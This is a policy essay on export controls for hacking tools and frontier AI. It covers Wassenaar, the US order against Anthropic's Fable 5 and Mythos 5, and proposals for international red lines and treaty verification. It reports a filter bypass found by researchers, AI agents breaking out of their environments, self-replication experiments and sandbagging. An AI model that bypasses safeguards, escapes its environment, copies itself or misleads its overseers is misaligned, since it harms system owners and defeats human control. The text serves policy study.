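American export controls, as Cremean (2026) defines them, restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a coded list of dual-use items. An exporter finds its product on the list, then considers the destination, the buyer and the likely use. These factors determine whether it can ship the product freely, can use a standing exemption, or must apply for a licence, which officials can refuse. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

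If an American company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in the United States, US law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, known as a deemed export. The controls do not apply to published software, so sending software abroad does not require a licence if anyone can already download it.

### What Wassenaar controlled in 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, that agree on common export control lists for weapons and dual-use goods. It is not a treaty, and each member applies the lists through its own law and decides which exports to license. China and Israel are not members, though Israel largely follows the lists.

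In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on intrusion software, which France and Britain had proposed. Researchers had been finding spyware from European companies such as Hacking Team and the makers of FinFisher on the devices of activists and journalists in Bahrain, Morocco and elsewhere. The definition covers software designed to avoid detection by a device's monitoring tools or to defeat its protections. The software must also take or change data, or alter how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

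The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement defined intrusion software but controlled only the export of related tools and technology. According to the arrangement's briefing slides, the entries cover systems and software for the "generation, command and control or delivery" of intrusion software, and technology for developing it. The spyware on a victim's phone therefore needed no licence, but the console that an intelligence agency used to install and control it did. The digital-rights group Access Now gave infection systems built into a spyware maker's administration platform as an example of what would count as delivery equipment.

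Experts who took part in the negotiations told the legal site Just Security that they wanted to curb the trade in commercial surveillance systems without restricting the malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that security researchers exchange. Controlling the software itself would also have meant that anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone was exporting it.

The protection for researchers was incomplete. An explanation of how an exploit gets past a phone's defences is arguably "technology" for developing intrusion software, so a researcher might have been free to send a foreign company the exploit but not the explanation the company needs to repair the flaw.

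### The American draft and its critics

The United States published its draft version of the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for products that included or supported exploits for unknown flaws. A security company with offices in three countries might have needed licences for its own engineers to discuss an attack on a customer.

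The bureau received almost 300 comments. *Information Security Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021) lists three main complaints: the entries covered more than their drafters had intended, ordinary security work would need too many licences, and the control on technology could cripple research. Some critics still supported controls on spyware. In joint comments, the digital-rights group EFF and others (2015) described the human-rights abuses behind the 2013 decision. They thought the draft would harm important research and testing tools, and recommended ways to narrow it.

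The government dropped the draft and returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text. In December 2017 the members agreed to exclude technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also excluded products limited to basic software updates, and narrowed the wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control".

### The American and European rules

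The United States issued its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the first Wassenaar decision. The rule has a broad exemption, whose main terms are below.

| Recipient | Can an exporter ship without a licence? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country, such as Iran or North Korea | No |
| A government body in a country of concern, a group that includes China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Generally no |
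| A private recipient in China, Russia and some other countries | Only certain recipients, such as banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies, or for disclosing flaws and responding to incidents |
| Most others | Yes |

An exporter loses the exemption if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without the owner's permission. This is a lower threshold than most of the computer-crime offences set, because a seller can lose the exemption through carelessness.

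The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms in its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) that an exploit is not a controlled item, even if its maker has kept it secret. The bureau also treats malware that can command other malware as uncontrolled intrusion software. This reading gives researchers more freedom, but it leaves a gap in the controls for any attack tool that spreads and directs copies of itself.

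The European Union had adopted the Wassenaar entries by the end of 2014. Its Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021, added a control on unlisted surveillance products. A government can require a licence to export such a product if it may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The rule depends heavily on what the customer will do with the product. But it covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance of people, so it has little bearing on an AI agent that breaks into a server to cheat on a test.

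A frontier model does not fit the intrusion-software entries well either. It can write exploits, which sounds like "generation", but the entries cover only software "specially designed or modified" for that purpose, and American rules exempt much software developed for general use from that category. A model retrained to run intrusions would be a stronger candidate, as would a scaffold built to direct hundreds of hacking agents.

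### Whether the controls reduced the trade

The controls have sometimes hurt individual companies. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general licence under which Hacking Team had exported outside the EU, so the company had to apply for a separate licence for each country. German prosecutors investigated the FinFisher companies over unlicensed sales to Turkey, and in 2023 they charged four former managers of the companies, which were insolvent by then.

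The wider spyware trade continued despite export controls. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counted 74 governments that had obtained spyware or phone-extraction tools from commercial suppliers between 2011 and 2023, including 56 that had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it. Governments can also license exports that campaigners would want stopped. Greece, for example, acknowledged in 2022 that it had licensed the sale of Predator spyware to Madagascar. This evidence does not show how much larger the trade would have been without controls, but it is hard to argue that the controls stopped repressive governments from buying.

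The US Bureau of Industry and Security estimated from 2020 data that 120 of 980 shipments, or about 5% by value, would need a licence. This estimate is inconclusive because the bureau had no shipment data for the new entries on intrusion tools and used data from older entries that the rule amended.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024, partly because export licensing did not cover much of the market for commercial hacking tools. It brings together states, companies and campaigners to work on accountability, precision, oversight and transparency in that market. At a second conference, in Paris in April 2025, more than 20 states backed a code of practice on how governments should buy, use and license such tools. In late 2025 the organisers began consulting on guidelines for the industry. The code is voluntary and accepts that governments may use these tools lawfully,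 so it does not ban them. Israel, home to many of the suppliers, did not endorse the code in Paris.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 12 order required a licence before any foreign national could access either model. It led Anthropic to switch off both for everyone, three days after their release. Both are built on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer filters and was available only to selected partners for defensive work.

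Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters let the Commerce Department act at once, without the usual public consultation, and the department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, and applies to specified countries such as China and Russia. The law firm wrote that using this second power to restrict every foreigner in the world had no precedent. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in the letter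 but threatened criminal and civil penalties.

A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's filters, prompted the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defended it. According to Sacks, the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and Anthropic refused when the government asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. He presented export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety.

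Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the danger, describing the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. This is strong evidence that the reported bypass gave attackers little, though it comes from the company with the most to lose. It is weaker evidence on whether a more serious bypass existed, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find one.

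More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the order, and the European Commission warned that such controls should not discriminate, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Rozenshtein warned that the order could also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

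The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it let selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's. The model with fewer filters therefore became available again first, which makes sense only because export restrictions depend on who the recipient is. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

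At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quicker warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. The order led to these changes but did not alter what the underlying model could do.

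The argument over weaker models shows a problem with any capability ban. If a regulator restricts only capabilities that attackers cannot already get elsewhere, each new release raises the level of capability permitted in the next. But a regulator that ignores what is already available may restrict a model that adds almost nothing to the danger.

### Whether using a model is an export

When a person uses Fable 5 over the internet, the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. The bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

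Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that a rival can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. It also suggests that Anthropic could claim the exemption for published software. That argument looks weaker to me, because the public could use Fable but could not obtain a copy of it.

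Rozenshtein's narrower theory is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain the information needed to develop attack tools. This fits awkwardly with the intrusion-software rules, under which a working exploit is uncontrolled but an unpublished explanation of how to develop one may need a licence, unless it serves to disclose a flaw or respond to an incident. On this theory, a filter would have to focus more on Fable's explanations than on its attacks. Lutnick's letter did not rely on the theory, since it restricted the models and named no category of answer.

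Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, which gave it grounds to argue that there was nothing left to decide. Whether access is an export therefore remains an open question.

### Later controls

Commerce is not publicly known to have issued a similar order against another named model, and has used requests instead. On the day Commerce partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. DW reports that the government had asked OpenAI to do this. A request needs no legal authority and is harder to challenge in court than an order.

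In November 2026 the bureau moved to control remote access to chips. Under its new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of the bureau's performance measure, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also gives the bureau a new power to send "is informed" letters about specified items. WilmerHale doubts whether the bureau has authority for all of this, because the Remote Access Security Act has not become law.

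The same rule removed the only entry for AI model parameters from the American list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration had created the entry in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The entry never applied to open-weight models, because published parameters were exempt. American export law now has no standing rule for dangerous models, though it has detailed rules for the hardware used to train them.

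Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Such restrictions would ease one of the main difficulties of a ban elsewhere, which is that people can download strong Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

### Code as speech

In the 1990s American law restricted the export of strong encryption programs, and two academics argued that this violated the constitutional protection of free speech. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, was a mathematics student at Berkeley who wanted to publish the source code of a program he had written. A panel of federal appeal judges ruled for him in *Bernstein* in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another and that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion with too few safeguards. The decision is still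 influential, but it is not binding because the court withdrew it so that more judges could hear the case. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is firmer authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because people use it to exchange information about programming. But the court added that code also performs functions, and that the government may restrict it for an important reason such as national security if the restriction burdens no more expression than necessary. In 2001, a third appeals court took the same approach to DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against publishing it because the order targeted what the program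 did.

A model's parameters are further from speech than any of these programs. They are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation of anything, although researchers learn from studying them. A court that followed the DeCSS decision would probably accept a ban on publishing the parameters of a dangerous model if the government could show that the danger was real and the ban narrow. A ban on training or running such a model would be easier to defend, since Bernstein and Junger were fighting for the right to publish. A law against papers explaining how to train one would be much harder to defend.

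The objection to official discretion in *Bernstein* applies quite well to the Lutnick letter, which gave Anthropic no reason and no standard to meet. A ban would be more likely to survive a court challenge if legislators published a threshold, set deadlines for officials and gave developers a quick appeal. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could do something similar under export law by identifying the technical features that concern it and putting them in a temporary category on the public list.

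### From limiting transfer to forbidding the thing

The Wassenaar members chose to control delivery systems instead of exploits, which supports a ban aimed at AI that can carry out a whole intrusion rather than at any AI that can find a flaw. They could control delivery systems alone because a spyware company's console is a separate product from its exploits. An AI agent, however, can use the same model parameters to find the flaw, write the exploit and direct the attack. The scaffold is the only separate part, and it is usually the easiest to rebuild.

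The 2017 exemptions fit AI models less well than they appear to. An official can check an exporter's claim to be disclosing a flaw, because there is a specific flaw and a company that can repair it. A developer that is still training a model has no recipient yet, so an official could judge its claim to be working for defenders only by its plans. The exemption for trusted recipients is more useful. A ban could let named hospitals, banks or security teams use a model that others may not, much as Commerce did with Mythos 5 on June 26. The ban would then be a licensing system, and people who fear that the model will escape from its developer would object that who the customers are makes no difference to that risk.

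Export law also does not cover most of the 2026 break-outs. When an OpenAI agent in internal use entered Australia's Medicare portal, only its commands crossed the border, and OpenAI had not supplied the model to anyone in Australia. A developer can fully comply with export controls by keeping a model in its home country, but an attack can still start there, as the Hugging Face attack did.

Open-weight models are the reverse case, because the developer gives them to everyone at once. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work on such models, but only at the right chokepoints. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more sceptical and thinks export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Both arguments support controlling chips. To control the model itself, a government would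 have to end the exemption for published parameters and require permission before publication. American courts are especially suspicious of such requirements.

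## An international ban and how it could be verified

An AI agent can attack computers in any country, so a country that banned agents that can break out of their environment would still be exposed to those built elsewhere. No treaty in force forbids such systems. Scientists and campaigners have asked for international limits since 2024, and the most detailed draft treaty would enforce them mainly by controlling computer chips.

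### The red lines proposed so far

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five red lines, published as the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people expressly approve and help. No system should be able to carry out autonomous cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Systems also should not be able to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines, which would cover sandbagging. The remaining two lines concern power-seeking and help with weapons of mass destruction.

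The scientists worded the lines on copying and hacking as limits on ability, so a model could cross them without misbehaving. That wording is hard to reconcile with the exception for human approval, because a model that can copy itself with permission can usually do so without it. Whether the systems that copied themselves in Pan and colleagues' experiment crossed the Beijing line depends on whether the researchers' instruction counts as approval and help. For the hacking line, the scientists set no figure for a serious loss.

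None of the Beijing lines mentions leaving a sandbox. The World Economic Forum (2025) came closer to a ban on break-outs by listing unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems among the things AI systems must not do.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign led by Niki Iliadis and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, began in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. It asked governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. More than 90 organisations have also signed, including the Chinese AI developer Z.ai.

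The campaign does not endorse a particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. One of its examples is a ban on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* describes two more: no AI should copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, and people must be able to shut a system down immediately if they lose control of it. The hacking example is much narrower than the Beijing line because it covers only uncontrolled release. OpenAI never released the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and a government could keep a hacking agent for its own use as long as it controlled the agent.

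These proposals have had some influence, mostly on voluntary policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify risk thresholds that frontier AI must not cross without effective safeguards, and 20 companies have made voluntary safety commitments, according to OECD's *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay by outside contributors. The Future Society, one of the campaign's founding groups, has since published *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which has chapters on loss of control and offensive hacking. Governments are not publicly known to have reached the agreement the campaign wanted.

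### Proving in advance that a model will stay within the limits

An article on the OECD site distinguishes red lines on how people use AI, such as a ban on using it for mass surveillance, from red lines on how AI systems behave, such as a ban on self-replication. It argues that self-replication is fairly easy to define because it involves identifiable actions and results. Power-seeking is harder to define, since an agent might acquire more computing power simply to finish a harmless job. The article suggests describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour first, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

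This method suits break-outs quite well. An agent that downloads a software package through the service provided for that purpose is clearly within its environment, and one that takes over a stranger's server is clearly outside it. An agent that uses its own password to open files it was told not to open would be in the grey area.

The essay's larger demand is that developers prove in advance that their systems will not cross a line. Nuclear regulators similarly require a very low probability of failure, whether or not the operator yet knows how to achieve it. But the contributors concede that most developers of today's language models probably could not provide such proof. A strict application of their rule would therefore stop the release of nearly all current models, including many that are poor at hacking. Supporters of a general pause would welcome this, but it undermines the campaign's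 claim that red lines are the lowest common denominator on which rival states can agree.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft of a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The draft has no article on break-outs, but it explains in unusual detail how states could verify a halt in AI progress.

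The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would oversee a technical body with its own staff, and each could veto that body's decisions. The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
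| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, was trained with about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one above the limit without a special exemption.

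For a run between the two limits, the developer would have to submit its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would be at the facility, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the technical body could order a pause.

To stop anyone from training in secret, the draft requires owners of large groups of AI chips to keep them in declared facilities. The requirement starts above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to locate these chips and bring them into declared sites. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long a hidden group of that size would need for a forbidden run:

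$$t = \frac{C}{n \times r \times u}$$

C is the number of operations in the run, n the number of chips, r the speed of each chip and u the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

Inspectors at declared sites could use cameras, measure electricity use and repeat some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. With present methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Restricting a data centre to slow cables could therefore make large training runs impractical while still letting it serve customers. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

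The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onward. This would be easier because a few companies dominate production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

### Limits on research and inspections

Chip controls would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the hidden group of 16 chips could train it in a week.

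The draft therefore bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research into more efficient AI chips and into training spread across many small sites. Researchers could not publish or teach the banned methods, but work on specialised systems such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Officials from the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 relevant researchers, which makes monitoring them more practical than it would be in most sciences. But the ban on publishing would face serious free-speech objections in American courts, and a small team with ordinary computers would be hard to find.

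Any member could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The Executive Council would have to approve it unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Once the council approved it, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Scher and colleagues modelled this mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council vote to stop it.

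The draft partly compensates by letting the United States and China gather their own intelligence and by requiring members to offer asylum to whistleblowers. Members could respond to an illegal project with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

### Why the draft limits computation instead of capability

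Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training according to what the resulting model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Testing the model afterwards might be too late, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. That would require much more intrusive monitoring. A limit on training computation also has an advantage for states that distrust each other, because a model can't get around it by deliberately performing badly on tests.

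Under the draft, the technical body could still test models trained within the limits, and lower the limits if those models proved more capable than expected.

The cost of this approach is that the treaty would do little about hacking skill that already exists. The models involved in the 2026 break-outs could stay in use. Developers could also add hacking skill without approaching the limits. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is:

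$$C \approx 6 \times N \times T$$

When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous biological knowledge to a model, they trained its 6.9 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens, which takes roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 1/800 of the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval. Teaching a model to hack might take more, but the gap is large enough that a treaty against break-outs would need separate rules on training tasks and on running existing models.

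Scher and colleagues did not propose restricting most uses of existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that verification would become harder the longer governments waited. The incidents of 2026 strengthen that warning, since a treaty signed now would take effect with many capable hacking models already in circulation.

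### What weapons treaties offer

Three long-standing arrangements use different mechanisms to control materials and knowledge that also have peaceful uses.

| Arrangement | What it forbids | How others check | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Agents and toxins without a peaceful justification | No inspectorate; complaints to the UN Security Council | A ban on developing hacking AI for attack, relying on each state's word |
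| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Toxic chemicals, unless intended for permitted purposes | Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections | The same ban, with inspectors examining training plans and records |
| Nuclear safeguards | Diverting declared material to weapons | Measurements, seals, cameras and inspections | Accounting for chips and their use |

The two conventions ban substances according to their purpose because a list of forbidden substances would go out of date and would prohibit legitimate work, such as keeping a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine. Under both conventions, the type and quantity must also suit the stated purpose. A laboratory might plausibly need a few grams of a toxin for research, but not a tonne.

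AI has no obvious equivalent of quantity. A company that tests its clients' defences can reasonably want a model as skilled as the best attacker, so great skill is not evidence of a hostile purpose. Inspectors might instead look for features that testers rarely need, such as training an agent to copy itself to strangers' machines or to hide from its own operator. A purpose test based on these features could work against deliberate weapons projects, but it would miss most of the 2026 break-outs because the developers involved were not trying to attack anyone.

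The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Governments later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors could catch cheats and feared that inspections would expose its companies' secrets. AI developers would raise the same objections.

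The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger record. By 2023, its inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013, hid part of its programme and used chemical weapons again. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection of another, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. Deleting a forbidden AI model would be harder to verify than destroying a chemical stockpile, because a country could keep a copy on a pocket-sized drive.

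Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of material, much as an auditor keeps accounts of money. For each period, they calculate the amount unaccounted for:

$$\text{Unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments and losses} - \text{closing stock}$$

Accounts of nuclear material rarely balance, even when they are honest. In 2003 Japan reported that it could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium after 25 years of work at its Tokai plant, though it later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so it also uses seals, cameras and inspections. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities, according to Scher and colleagues.

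Chips are the best counterpart to nuclear material because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. Inspectors could account for computation by comparing what the chips could have done with the work their owner declared. But a site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days at full speed, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would use only about 2% of its capacity. Chips often sit idle or run below full speed, which could easily explain a gap of that size. Inspectors therefore could not rely on the totals and would have to monitor how the owner used the chips, as MIRI's draft proposes.

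### Governments that want AI for hacking

A ban would take away something governments want for themselves. In March 2026, China protested at reports that the US Department of Defense was exploring partnerships with AI companies to build tools for scouting and possibly attacking Chinese infrastructure, according to OECD's *China Raises Concerns Over US Plans for AI-Powered Cyber Operations* (2026). Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, quoted by China Daily, called the United States "the largest source of instability in cyberspace" and accused it of having already established itself in Chinese networks. American agencies made a similar accusation in 2024, saying Chinese state hackers had established themselves in American energy, water and transport systems.

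Supporters can reply that states have often limited a weapon without giving it up. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and both kept their arsenals. A treaty could similarly ban only agents that choose targets and spread by themselves, and leave human hackers and their tools alone. Governments have a selfish reason to accept this, because an agent that escapes from a military laboratory might attack its own country's networks. In a modest precedent for AI, China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* notes.

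But that promise came with no inspections, and military sites would be the hardest to inspect under any AI treaty. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter checks at sensitive facilities, with less access for foreigners. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but a state that wanted a secret hacking agent would build it at such a site.

Enforcement is another difficulty. MIRI's draft lists cyber operations among the ways to stop an illegal AI project, and Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malicious software reportedly created jointly by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Such operations are consistent with a treaty against superintelligence, but a treaty against AI hacking would have to specify which hacking tools its enforcers could keep, and every exception would give other members a reason to keep something similar.

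### Would a rival cheat?

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats without getting caught and loses L if others catch it, and that they catch it with probability d. Cheating pays on average if:

$$(1-d)G > dL$$

If a country would gain nine times as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, the treaty deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 90%. People who expect superintelligence to give its owner lasting dominance think the gain is enormous, so they doubt that any inspection system could be good enough.

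Scher and colleagues dispute the value of G, arguing that a state gains nothing by cheating if superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether leaders would believe this, and they acknowledge that leaders did not in 2025.

This argument is much weaker for a treaty that covers only AI that can break into computers. A reliable hacking agent would be very useful to an intelligence service and would not obviously endanger the state that owned it. States might therefore have more reason to cheat on a narrow ban on break-outs than on a ban on superintelligence, even though the narrow ban would restrict them less.

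Over time, a country could also have less to lose from getting caught breaking the ban. China still depends partly on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment, so the threat of losing them is a deterrent, but it will weaken as China's own industry improves. A treaty would last longer if membership brought benefits that a country could not easily replace, such as a share in the profits of safe AI projects.

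The United States and China currently have little trust in each other. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused four Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge (Associated Press, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. One of the four, Z.ai, had signed the call for red lines. *Red Lines* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes Chinese AI as a serious threat and argues that the Communist Party uses it for political control and competition between great powers. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a leading Chinese university, argues that the two governments should discuss safety despite their rivalry, because the worst AI risks cross borders and neither government can manage them alone.

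Countries also have a reason not to pause alone, which is that developers elsewhere could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but the rest of the world did not, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Regulators that answer to the government

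ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that can shut down training runs without political interference. In China, regulators work within a system the Communist Party controls, and a ministry or a powerful company could press them to ignore a violation. Local officials depend on successful companies for growth and prestige, so they might also warn a leading AI developer in their city before an inspection or help it hide a bad result.

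China's campaign against air pollution shows how this can happen. From 2013 the central government set strict targets, but some local governments protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and tampering with air monitors. Enforcement improved when the central government sent its own inspection teams, which did not depend on local officials. This suggests the central government can enforce a rule if it wants to, but such inspections offer no protection if the central government itself decides to cheat.

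A treaty could rely less on regulators' independence and more on evidence that outsiders can check. China's nuclear regulators are not independent of the Communist Party, but the country has built a well-regarded civil nuclear safety system and accepts IAEA inspections at some civilian plants. MIRI's draft takes this approach by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to approve each medium-sized training run. A compromised national regulator could not approve a run alone, although it might still help to conceal one.

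The United States has the same problem. American regulators have yielded to industry, for example at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and a president who wanted to win an AI race could pressure a domestic regulator. Foreign inspectors would help there too, though American companies would probably resist giving Chinese officials access to their training code.

### Countries outside the treaty

A developer could move to a country that had not joined the ban. To make this difficult, MIRI's draft would have members generally refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members, while members could keep using chips under supervision. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but cannot join many treaties. It does not belong to the IAEA, but it considers itself bound by the principles of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency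 and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

An international ban, like a national one, would be harder to enforce against someone running a downloaded model. MIRI's draft agreement leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and 16 can run a powerful open-weight model, so member countries would also have to prevent the publication of such models.

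Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, but their markets and laws still matter. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 19 such countries and the European Union as of July 2026. It covered risk assessment, model testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

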